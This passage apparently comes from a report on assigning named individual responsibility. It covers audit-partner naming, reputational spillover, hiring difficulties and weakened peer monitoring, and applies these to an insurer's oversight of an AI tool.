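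Naming a person can also spread reputational damage to companies that have done nothing wrong. The magazine CFO describes an experiment in which people chose between companies to invest in after one of them had to correct its accounts. About 77% chose the company with the best results when they knew only that it shared an audit firm with the company that made the correction. The share fell to about 63% when they also knew that the same partner had led both audits. The threat of such damage gives partners a reason to be careful.

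Good candidates may refuse a post that exposes them to such risks, and the PRA's evaluation found that a few firms had trouble hiring executives for the posts with the broadest duties. Higher pay and insurance for legal costs can help, but changing the job would often be better. A candidate may ask for a testing budget and the power to suspend a system before she accepts, and she would need both to do the job well. If every competent candidate refuses, the board has probably given the post too little power for its responsibilities.

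Colleagues may stop paying attention to work once someone else is named as responsible for it. In Basu and Shekhar's (2019) economic model of the US audit rule, naming partners gives each of them more reason to protect their own reputation but less reason to monitor the others. Under some conditions, the loss of monitoring outweighs the gain. An insurer that makes its head of claims the owner of an AI tool should therefore keep the chief risk officer responsible for testing it independently.
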